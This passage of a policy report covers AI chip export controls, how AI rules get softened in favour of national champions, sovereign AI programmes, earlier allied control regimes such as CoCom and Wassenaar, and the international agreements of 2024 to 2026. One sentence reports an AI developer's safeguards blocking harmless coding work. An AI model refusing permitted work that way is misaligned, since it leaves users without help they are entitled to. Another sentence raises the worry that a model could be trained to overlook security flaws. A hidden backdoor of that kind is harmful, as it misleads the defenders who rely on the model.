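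The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the limit equals the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the kind of arithmetic common in training. If the chips sustain 40% of their top speed, together they do

750 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second.

At that rate, it would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. But training Kimi K2, an efficient Chinese model from 2025, took only about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which these chips could do in under four months. The rule makes very large training runs abroad much harder for Chinese companies. It would not necessarily stop a developer that trains models efficiently, or one that rents smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres to run a model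 it has already trained.

Three Pax Silica members, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Israel, faced new restrictions just after promising to protect technology together. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires one for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions among organisations the US government has already approved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The law firm also expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers of advanced chips. Factories now need a licence to hand over certain chips unless BIS recognises the designer, and Israeli firms cannot use one of the two routes to recognition. Israel had signed the Pax Silica declaration a day before BIS filed the rule. Its head of AI policy, Erez Askal, called the signing a step towards "Collaborative Sovereignty",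 according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*.

The treatment of American companies is the best recent example of a security rule favouring a country's own firms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies with a US headquarters or parent can receive chips in Singapore and the other four countries without a licence, as long as the supplier reports the transaction. Suppose an American and a Singaporean company each order 1,000 chips for neighbouring data centres, and each chip earns $2 an hour. If the Singaporean company waits 90 days for a licence, it loses about $4.3 million in revenue, and some of its customers may switch to the American company.

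BIS has a security reason for the exemption. It sees a higher than normal risk that chips in these five countries will reach forbidden users, and US authorities can punish an American parent company more easily than a foreign one. The rule also makes Nvidia and its American competitors lose revenue from Chinese-owned customers, and no public evidence shows that officials wrote the exemption to help US cloud companies. Still, auditing each operator would address the risk more directly, since a careful Singaporean operator is safer than a careless American one. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so it could still require such audits.

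The rule also removed an export control on model weights, which the Biden administration had written in January 2025 for unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The government never enforced the control, but allies could at least read its threshold. Now they have to rely on the Commerce Department's case-by-case decisions, such as its private letter to Anthropic in June.

### Whether companies get limits softened

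Many Europeans suspect that governments weaken AI rules to help a national champion. France, Germany and Italy tried to do this in 2023, as the EU was finishing the AI Act, by arguing for codes of conduct without immediate penalties instead of binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. France was home to Mistral and Germany to Aleph Alpha, two young developers that had lobbied against strict rules. The final law nevertheless includes binding duties and fines. Its threshold of 10^25 FLOP spared smaller European developers at the time, but lawmakers also wanted a threshold that covered only the most advanced models, so it is hard to know whether lobbying affected the number.

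Lobbying continued over the Code of Practice. The drafters held separate workshops for developers, and campaign groups complained that this gave companies privileged access. The drafters also moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list, over the objections of members of the European Parliament. Signatories still had to assess the risk of models helping with cyber attacks. If companies did weaken the code, they mainly weakened its protection of people's rights.

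The 2026 Omnibus is a better test because companies had put their demands in writing. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years, for both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk uses by 12 to 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models. The technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, so lobbying was not the only reason for the delay.

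New York did weaken its frontier rules. The state legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from releasing a model if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. After heavy lobbying by technology companies, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the maximum penalty to $3 million. A year earlier, several large developers had opposed a California bill stricter than that state's present law, and the governor vetoed it. The two states' laws are the only binding frontier rules in the United States.

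A national champion can change a government's decision without any improper influence. In the earlier example, the poorly defended country restricted a model because the expected loss of €2 billion a year exceeded the benefit of €1.5 billion. If the developer were a domestic company that added €0.6 billion in jobs and tax revenue, the benefit would rise to €2.1 billion. The government would then allow the release, although the model would be just as dangerous to the country and its allies.

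The same interest appears in a dispute over chip-making machines. Members of the US Congress are adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would further restrict what the Dutch company ASML can sell to Chinese customers and which of their machines it can service. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the measure. ASML stands to lose business in China, so the governments seem to be resisting a security limit to protect a company. They may also object in principle to Congress deciding what a European company can sell, and the two motives are hard to separate.

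But companies do not always want weaker rules. OpenAI has called for compulsory testing, a US trade group has asked Congress for a single rulebook, and nine companies joined the Paris Declaration's plan for a standard format for test results. A developer that sells in five markets might spend €4 million on a separate safety file for each, or €20 million in total. If all five governments accepted a single, more demanding file that cost €9 million, the developer would save €11 million and the governments would get better evidence.

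The savings disappear if the common rule also delays the product. If a month's wait for approval costs €50 million in sales, the same developer will oppose the rule. Companies can therefore be useful partners for governments that want common tests, report formats and incident-reporting deadlines, but they are much less likely to support a common power to stop a release. A single rulebook can also remove stricter rules, as critics fear the US bill to override state laws would do.

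### Europe and the middle powers build their own

The June order gave the case for sovereign AI a concrete example. Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) quotes Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who said on his way to the G7 summit that the order showed the need to "build out and diversify". Europe's effort to rely less on American technology had started earlier. France, for instance, had begun to make its civil servants replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video system, though this costs far less than replacing a frontier model.

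Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, proposed a commercial answer at the summit. His company had bought Aleph Alpha earlier in the year, and he wanted to extend its partnerships from Canada and Germany to all G7 countries, with a standard that guarantees customers "ownership of models, data, and local compute". He was selling his own product, but the argument has substance. If a hospital has the model on its own servers, no foreign official can switch it off, though the hospital would still need the developer for new versions and probably an American company for new chips.

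Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, also attended, and in December he signed a pledge in Paris with the leaders of six EU countries and seven other large companies. CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos* lists the others as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. According to IO+, these companies want lighter regulation more than subsidies. Mistral and ASML plan to build computing capacity in Europe for training models. ASML has a direct interest in the success of European AI because it has invested €1.7 billion in Mistral and owns about 11% of it. The French presidency's estimate that the companies' plans could add €150 billion a year to the European economy is a political forecast. The roughly 30 projects that 80 companies presented at the same summit are worth a little over €3 billion, which is a firmer figure.

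Governments have promised larger sums:

| Government | Main purpose | Amount announced |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to five AI "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips | €20 billion, including private money (2025) |
| UK | A unit that invests in British AI companies and capabilities | Up to £500 million (2025) |
| Canada | Computing power for Canadian researchers and companies | C$2 billion over five years (2024) |
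| Japan | Support for the chip and AI industries | More than ¥10 trillion by fiscal year 2030 (2024) |
| South Korea | A competition to build national AI models | About 530 billion won (2025) |

The amounts are not directly comparable. Japan's total of roughly $65 billion includes chip factories, whereas South Korea's programme is specifically about models. Announcements also run well ahead of construction. In June 2026 the gigafactories were still plans, The Straits Times reported, and the Commission had only just proposed its laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. The European Parliament and the member governments must approve them. In December the Commission was still preparing a fund to buy stakes in AI and chip companies.

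South Korea's competition shows how hard it is to decide what counts as sovereign. The government eliminated the internet company Naver in January 2026 after finding that its model relied on a component from China's Alibaba. SK Telecom, which led another of the five original teams, was helping to build a national alternative while relying on an American model, Anthropic's Mythos, for its own defence. US officials reportedly objected to the company's use of Mythos.

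That combination makes sense as long as the American model is better. The danger is that governments count their own model as a success and then press hospitals and power companies to use only that model.

### What a second supplier adds to defence

Suppose a power company uses an American model that finds 100 serious flaws a month in its software. A domestic model finds 40 a month, including 10 that the American model misses. Once a year, an export order interrupts the American service for 18 days (about 0.6 of a month), as happened in June.

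| Model used | Flaws found in a year |
|---|---|
| American only | 1,140 |
| Domestic only | 480 |
| Both | 1,278 |

The company does best with both models and far worse with the domestic one alone. Adding the domestic model to the American one helps the company find 138 more flaws, but it would have missed only 24 of these because of the interruption. The American model would have missed the other 114 anyway. If the domestic developer trains its model on the American one's answers, or on much the same data, the company could lose most of those 114. A short interruption once a year would then hardly justify spending billions on a national model.

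If the cut-off were permanent, however, the company would find 480 flaws a year with the domestic model and none without it. Allied governments have to decide how likely a permanent cut-off is. The United States restored general access to Fable 5 in less than three weeks, but three months later it withheld new models from the UK's testing institute. In Paris, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen mentioned the United States and China together as countries that had restricted access to advanced technology, which a European leader would hardly have done a few years ago.

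Open-weight models are a cheaper form of insurance, since no government can withdraw them. Mistral and several Chinese developers publish some. An organisation needs servers and skilled staff to run one, but its government does not have to pay to train the model. Security officials may hesitate to let a Chinese model examine a power grid's software, even on a machine with no internet connection, because it could have been trained to overlook flaws. A modest allied programme to test and maintain a few trustworthy open models might therefore do more for continuity of access than another national champion.

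European data centres that use American chips also remain dependent on the United States. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the November rule can apply to chips already installed abroad. A European data centre with Nvidia chips will need authorisation from BIS if it later starts to sell more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese-owned companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data-centre operators in allied countries to check who owns their customers. An allied government may agree with the rule's purpose, but it cannot call the chips sovereign in the strict sense if it needs another country's permission to change how it uses them.

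The dependence is mutual, because making the most advanced chips, including those of American companies, requires ASML's machines. This gives the Netherlands some bargaining power, but using it would also hurt European customers, who buy the same chips. The dependence is probably more valuable as a reason for both sides to avoid sudden restrictions than as a threat.

Separate national programmes waste money when each pays for its own training run. If four governments each buy a quarter of the computation they could afford together, and the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, each national model will be about two years behind the joint one. That is at least twice the head start Anthropic expected its restricted model to give defenders. In June 2026, Canada announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative together, which could avoid some of this waste.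 The partners would have to decide who controls the weights and promise not to cut one another off, or a member could end up in the same position as Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

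## What earlier allied control lists achieved

Allied governments have been trying to agree on technical limits for exports since 1949, usually while their own companies competed for the sales that the limits would forbid. The limits have covered machine tools, computers, hacking software and chip-making equipment. None of these is quite like an AI model that customers use over the internet, but they raised much the same disputes over where to set the limits and whose companies would lose business.

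### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) decided which goods Western countries would keep from the Soviet Union and its allies. It began work in January 1950 with the United States and six western European countries, and most of NATO and Japan soon joined. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, describes the three lists CoCom's members kept, which covered weapons, nuclear materials, and "dual-use" goods with both civilian and military uses, such as jet engines and computers. They argued mostly about dual-use goods. The embargo list grew to 285 items during the Korean War and had shrunk to 118 by 1958.

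A company that wanted to sell a listed product asked its own government, which took the request to CoCom's weekly meeting in Paris, where any member could block the sale. In 1977 members considered 1,087 requests and refused only 31, of which the United States had objected to 30. In 1976 and 1977 together, members refused 67 requests, none of them from US companies, which had made about 40% of all requests. French officials suspected that some members blocked a product until their own companies could make it. A more innocent explanation for the American record is that Washington had the longest national list and screened out weak requests before they reached Paris.

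The committee was also slow. Its rules allowed 18 days for a first decision on a request, which is as long as the entire US order against Anthropic's models lasted in June 2026. The United States missed the 18-day deadline more often than any other country.

CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Each government enforced the list through its own licences and courts. A member could declare a national interest and sell against the committee's wishes, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment this happened only about a dozen times in 30 years. At first, members complied partly because they depended on US aid. Later, many of their products contained American technology, which they could not resell without a US licence.

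Export limits worked badly when only one member imposed them. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the US company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, and a French company won the contract.

The best-known violation of CoCom's rules began in 1980, when the KGB told a Japanese trading company that it wanted machines for making large ship propellers. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba, shipped four to a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983, and Norway's state-owned arms maker Kongsberg supplied the electronic controls. The machines could move their cutting tools along nine axes, far more than CoCom allowed. Toshiba Machine's licence application described a simpler model, and Japanese officials believed it. CoCom learned of the sale only in December 1985, when an employee of the trading company wrote to it.

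A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two employees suspended sentences. The US Congress was much angrier, and in 1988 it passed penalties for foreign companies that broke CoCom's rules. But the essay *The Return of Export Controls* explains that Congress had to soften the penalties for Toshiba and Kongsberg because the US military needed their products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

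The Toshiba machines probably helped make Soviet submarines quieter and harder to track, but nobody has shown by how much, and the harm from the sale is still disputed. American officials blamed the sale for the quieter submarines, and some members of Congress put the cost of regaining the lost advantage at up to $30 billion. However, the submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. The Walker spy ring in the US Navy had also shown the Soviet Union how easily the Americans could hear its submarines, and Norwegian police later found that companies in several other Western countries had sold it similar machines in the 1970s. Anthropic raised the same problem of alternative sources in June 2026, when it argued that other models could produce the attack code that worried the US government.

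CoCom as a whole is just as hard to judge. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) cites the woeful state of Soviet-bloc technology after the bloc collapsed as evidence of its effect. The embargo must have contributed, though central planning would have held back Soviet industry anyway. CoCom closed in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict.

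A smuggled milling machine keeps working after the seller finds out who has it. The developer of a hosted AI model can close a customer's account, but a stolen copy of the weights is more like the smuggled machine, because the developer cannot shut it off.

### Computer speed limits

Governments could set the export threshold for computers as a number. In the 1990s the United States measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and companies needed a licence to export any computer faster than the limit. The table shows the limits for countries such as Russia and China.

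| Date | Limit |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS for military buyers, 20,000 for civilian ones |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new measure) |
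| Until March 2023 | 29 weighted teraflops |
| From March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002, doubling about once a year. Without these increases, exporters would have needed a licence for ordinary office equipment. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit.

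In *Export Controls*, Johnson (2000) testified for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the July 1999 limits for military buyers matched the expected speed of computers with four and eight Intel processors. The government raised the limits even though it admitted that computers below the new ones had important military uses, such as designing aircraft and detecting submarines. American engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on machines of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, which the new limits let the Russian and Chinese armed forces buy without a licence.

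The government argued that such machines were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable", but no law or regulation defined either term. US manufacturers warned that foreign competitors would take their customers, but GAO's *Export Controls* found in 1998 that the manufacturers had reported no such losses in the countries concerned. In 2002, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the auditors concluded that the government had not adequately justified the increase to 190,000 MTOPS either.

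Much of the supply was American, as the auditors said. But the United States generally did not restrict exports of the processors inside these computers, and a buyer could link many cheap machines into a cluster that rivalled a supercomputer, so by then a limit on complete computers was very hard to enforce.

Allies had less and less say over the limit. The United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, had coordinated their sales since 1984. In 1993 the United States raised the limit in their agreement to 2,000 MTOPS without Japan's consent. Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. From 1997 Congress required the president to justify each increase for the most sensitive countries and then wait six months, a period later cut to 60 days. These rules slowed the increases but did not stop them.

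Enforcement was patchy too. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers, and moving them to a commercial centre took two years of negotiations. In January 2002 US officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections abroad, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

The measure itself also became outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by up to a factor of two, because it counted simple operations on short numbers. The new measure counts only arithmetic on long, 64-bit numbers. It multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips that the US government considered more important for security, and by 0.3 for other processors. A computer with ordinary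 processors that did 2.5 trillion operations per second scored

2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75 weighted teraflops,

exactly the limit for a licence. A vector machine reached it at only 0.83 trillion.

This was a sensible correction in 2006, but AI training mostly uses short numbers, so the Commerce Department had to devise another measure when it restricted AI chips in 2022. The limit on ordinary computers has also kept rising, if more slowly. Governments last raised it because database servers for banks and hospitals were about to exceed it. They expected the new level to leave room for only "a few years' growth", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

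Developers now get around compute thresholds for AI models by training more efficiently, much as buyers got around the old limits by clustering computers.

### The control that caught defenders

The new computer measure came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced CoCom in 1996. It has 42 members, including Russia, and all of them have to agree before the common list changes, but each government issues its own licences. Unlike in CoCom, no member can veto another's sale, and one member may sell what another has just refused to sell.

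In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their control list. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces this to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western products. Britain and France proposed the control. They had to describe what the software does, because software has no speed or number of axes to measure.

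The members defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat protective measures, and to extract data or make a program follow outside instructions. They restricted the products that create, deliver or operate this software, but not the software itself. They also restricted the "technology" for developing it, which includes technical knowledge.

Defenders need the same knowledge. Suppose a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a German company's hospital software and writes a short program that exploits it, to prove the flaw is real. The program fits the definition of intrusion software, and her notes on how it works are technology for developing such software. She might therefore need a licence to send the notes to the only company that can fix the flaw, while the hospitals that use the software remain exposed.

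Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) warned that the Wassenaar definitions could do extensive harm to research and defensive software. Even the campaign group Privacy International, which had pressed the British government to restrict spyware exports, was worried. Its *Export controls and the implications for security research tools* describes how hard it is to write a rule that covers a product's variants without accidentally covering other things.

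In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that went further than the Wassenaar text. The draft had no exception for security research, and it covered the commercial tools companies use to test their own defences. The department received almost 300 comments. The security companies Symantec and FireEye objected that the definition covered ordinary protective products, because these also change how other programs run. The department withdrew the draft.

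The United States could decline to apply the control, but it could not correct the common text alone. Its first attempt to renegotiate failed in December 2016. A year later the other members agreed to three changes, which the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sets out. The text now refers to "command and control" of intrusion software, a more precise description of malicious tools. It also exempts technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident, and excludes products that only provide basic software updates.

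The US rule took effect in 2022, nine years after the original agreement and seven years after the EU added the control to its own list. Exporters can send most of these products to most countries without a licence, unless they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the product on a computer system without the system owner's consent.

It is hard to credit the control with much success against spyware. Hinck notes that reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern rulers continued. Because the control requires a licence rather than banning sales, a government can approve a sale it wants.

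Of the four cases, this one is closest to the present dispute over AI models. A hospital's security team and a criminal can use the same model to find a flaw and write an exploit. The 2017 exemptions depend on what people are doing with the knowledge, which is often hard for an exporter to know. The developer of a hosted model can at least see its customers' requests but still has to guess their purpose. Anthropic's repaired safeguards for Fable 5 also blocked some harmless coding work.

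Russia's membership has since made Wassenaar less useful to allies. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members found it harder to agree on new controls. In 2024, the United States and several allies adopted similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making tools.

### Chip-making machines and the ranking of countries

The United States had already acted outside Wassenaar on 7 October 2022, when it restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It did so alone, although Dutch and Japanese companies make much of that equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. Under US pressure, the Netherlands had withheld a licence to sell those machines to China since 2019, but ASML could still sell China many of its older machines.

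The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did so for some of ASML's older machines in September. American equipment makers therefore spent most of a year under restrictions that their competitors did not face. Chinese companies also bought what they could in the meantime, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

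No committee could block these measures, and each government enforced its own. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States a legal basis for restricting them and gave it a strong bargaining position. It has used this power to push its allies, and has exempted those that adopt similar controls. The trade economist Bown (2023) argues that effective controls require fully engaging allies instead of imposing unilateral bans. The months before Japan and the Netherlands acted support his argument, though the two countries probably would not have acted so soon if the United States had not gone first.

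The controls have slowed China without stopping it. It still cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet machines, but in 2023 the Chinese company SMIC used older types of machine to make a fairly advanced phone chip for Huawei. The Netherlands extended its controls in 2024 and 2025. The servicing of machines already in China remains in dispute, and the MATCH Act, now before Congress, would restrict servicing further despite Dutch and French objections.

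The threshold for AI chips proved easier to get around. In 2022 it combined a chip's processing speed with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 chip that calculated as fast but exchanged data more slowly, so it needed no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules to cover that version too. Political decisions can also change the threshold. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue.

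The most ambitious control was the Biden administration's "AI diffusion" rule, issued in January 2025, a week before the president left office. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, could buy almost none. The rest faced a cap, initially about 50,000 advanced chips per country over three years, but could qualify for more.

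Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the capped group, including Poland and Portugal, which are also in NATO. The European Commission objected at once. The United States had ranked countries in a similar way for computer exports in 1996, and it kept Bulgaria in the same group as Russia and China until 2006, two years after Bulgaria joined NATO.

The 2025 rule also required a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with at least 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies based in the 18 partner countries. It applied to copies of the weights, so a foreign customer could still query a model on an American server. The rule exempted openly published models and closed models weaker than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved.

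On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, so it was never tested. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and had offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Allies in the lower group gained from the withdrawal, but the 18 partners lost a written promise of favourable treatment and still had none when the June 2026 order arrived.

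### Which lessons apply to AI

Governments had to revise every numerical threshold in these cases, and AI will give them less time to do so. Wassenaar's members normally revise their lists once a year, whereas the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, which no model could defeat at first, was defeated by several within months. An automatic adjustment like the one in the 2025 rule would keep a limit from covering models that anyone can download, but it would not show that those models are safe. The computer limits also followed the market, and governments ended up releasing machines that could help to design a fighter aircraft.

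The dispute over intrusion software suggests that rule-makers should consult defenders and write exemptions before a control takes effect, because a correction that needs everyone's consent can take years. Those who drafted the June order could have learned from the Wassenaar experience, but they made no exception for the allied organisations that Anthropic had just invited to look for flaws.

One supplier's lead can keep an export control in place even when allies dislike it, as happened with ASML's machines. The United States has similar power over the best closed models, but probably for a shorter time, because Chinese developers release freely downloadable models that can already complete some of the same attacks, whereas no company except ASML has sold an extreme-ultraviolet machine. Each time the United States uses this power, it also gives allies another reason to pay for a model of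 their own.

Other parts of the record are less relevant. Inspectors could look for a milling machine in a shipyard, but they cannot find every copy of a file. Earlier lists aimed mainly to keep technology from particular foreign governments, whereas a criminal in an allied country can misuse an AI model without anything crossing a border. None of these arrangements obliged one member to supply another, which is what a Dutch grid operator without access to Mythos 5 would want from an agreement today.

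## What the agreements of 2024 to 2026 bind, and how a common rule could work

None of the four main international agreements on frontier models since May 2024 legally requires a government to restrict a dangerous model or to let an ally use one. Governments and companies have promised to test models, report incidents and consult each other, but they have not agreed on a penalty for breaking those promises. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, joined the first two agreements but not the last two.

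| Agreement | Signatories | Capability threshold | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU; 16 companies made separate promises | Each company sets its own | Mainly the companies | Nothing stated |
| G7 statement at Evian, 17 June 2026 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US | None reported | Officials study the risks | Nothing reported |
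| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September 2026 | Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission | Mentioned but not defined | Independent evaluators and perhaps a new institution | Nothing stated |
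| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the UK; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia | None | National authorities and independent evaluators | Nothing beyond national law |

### The Seoul promise to define thresholds

In Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to define the point at which a model's risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that point. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU, a wider group than the leaders in the table, hoped to have proposals for shared thresholds by then.

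The leaders concentrated on science. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they affirm the importance of open cooperation on safety research. The UK government also announced that a new network of institutes would share information about models' abilities and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents". The network became the International Network, whose joint tests are probably the summit's most useful result.

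Most of the companies published thresholds, but each chose its own, and governments never produced the shared ones. In Paris more than 60 countries signed a statement mostly about economic opportunity. The United States and Britain rejected even that, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulate or stagnate* (2025). Their reasons were nearly opposite. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*, quotes US Vice President JD Vance's warning that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry, and a British spokesman's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance". Olson wanted the summit to turn the companies' promises into requirements and set clearer capability levels that would trigger further audits.

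Parts of the Seoul promise later became binding through California's law on safety plans and the EU's AI Act. A voluntary promise can give lawmakers a text to start from, but the shared threshold still does not exist.

### Evian and the Call for Control

Of the three 2026 texts, only the G7 statement has American support. The Straits Times reports that the leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study frontier models. The trusted-partner scheme remained a separate discussion. All seven governments may have been able to accept the study because it commits none of them to a limit.

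Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a more ambitious text at the United Nations in September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, perhaps because another country had joined or because Finland had signed twice, through its president and its prime minister. Thirteen of the original 20 countries belong to NATO, the EU or the Five Eyes.

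Stanciuc also names the most important absentees: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, preferred to develop safety standards through the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) guesses that France wanted to start its own text instead of signing someone else's. That guess is more plausible now that President Macron has produced the Paris Call, seven weeks after the Finnish and Norwegian one. The published Call does not explain the absence of the United States or China.

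The signatories call for mandatory testing before release, but they address the demand to companies, and only governments can make testing mandatory. The EU has already done so, while Canada and Australia, whose prime ministers both signed, have no such law. The two countries may reasonably doubt that a law of their own would influence a developer in San Francisco, which is a good argument for the third request in the Call.

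### An institution that convenes states

The third request is that UN member states consider setting up an international body that could write common standards, help check that states and companies follow them, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the Call does not itself create an agency, specify the thresholds or make testing compulsory. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea the same day, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

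Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors have a physical quantity to look for, since the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that number has hardly changed in decades. An AI threshold needs a test, and tests become outdated quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network did within months. A threshold set at that level would soon have made emergency meetings routine.

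Speed is another difficulty. An exile group revealed Iran's undeclared enrichment site at Natanz in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose its first sanctions on Iran until December 2006. After the American and British institutes published their test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, states would have had four days to agree on a response before the model's planned release for download. In that time they would also have had to persuade its developer, a company in a country that has not signed the Call. If the institution had to send serious cases to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, the United States or China could also veto any action against its own developers.

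The Call leaves the hardest choices for later negotiation: who sets the threshold and replaces it when it becomes outdated, who gets access to unreleased models, and what the states that meet are expected to do. Developers currently grant such access by agreement or because national law requires it. If the only duty is to attend, governments could join easily, but a developer might ignore the meeting.

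AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil-rights group, considers the whole approach too slow. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argues that a global agreement will take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws against leading developers now. He is right that enforcement can start without a new institution. But an EU fine would not give Kenya a test result it can trust, and the signatories also want countries in every region to have access to expertise and evaluation.

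Governments might agree more easily on a narrower institution. In October about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body to set standards for isolating models during tests and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Governments could create this body without first agreeing on a capability threshold. A few days earlier, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, although the Commission's president had signed the Call in September.

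### What the Paris signatories promised

Macron gathered about 50 participants on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. The French government published the result as the Paris Call, and the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs as the Paris Declaration. The Dutch page lists nine governments and nine companies, but early press reports give different lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists ten companies, including Japan's Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list.

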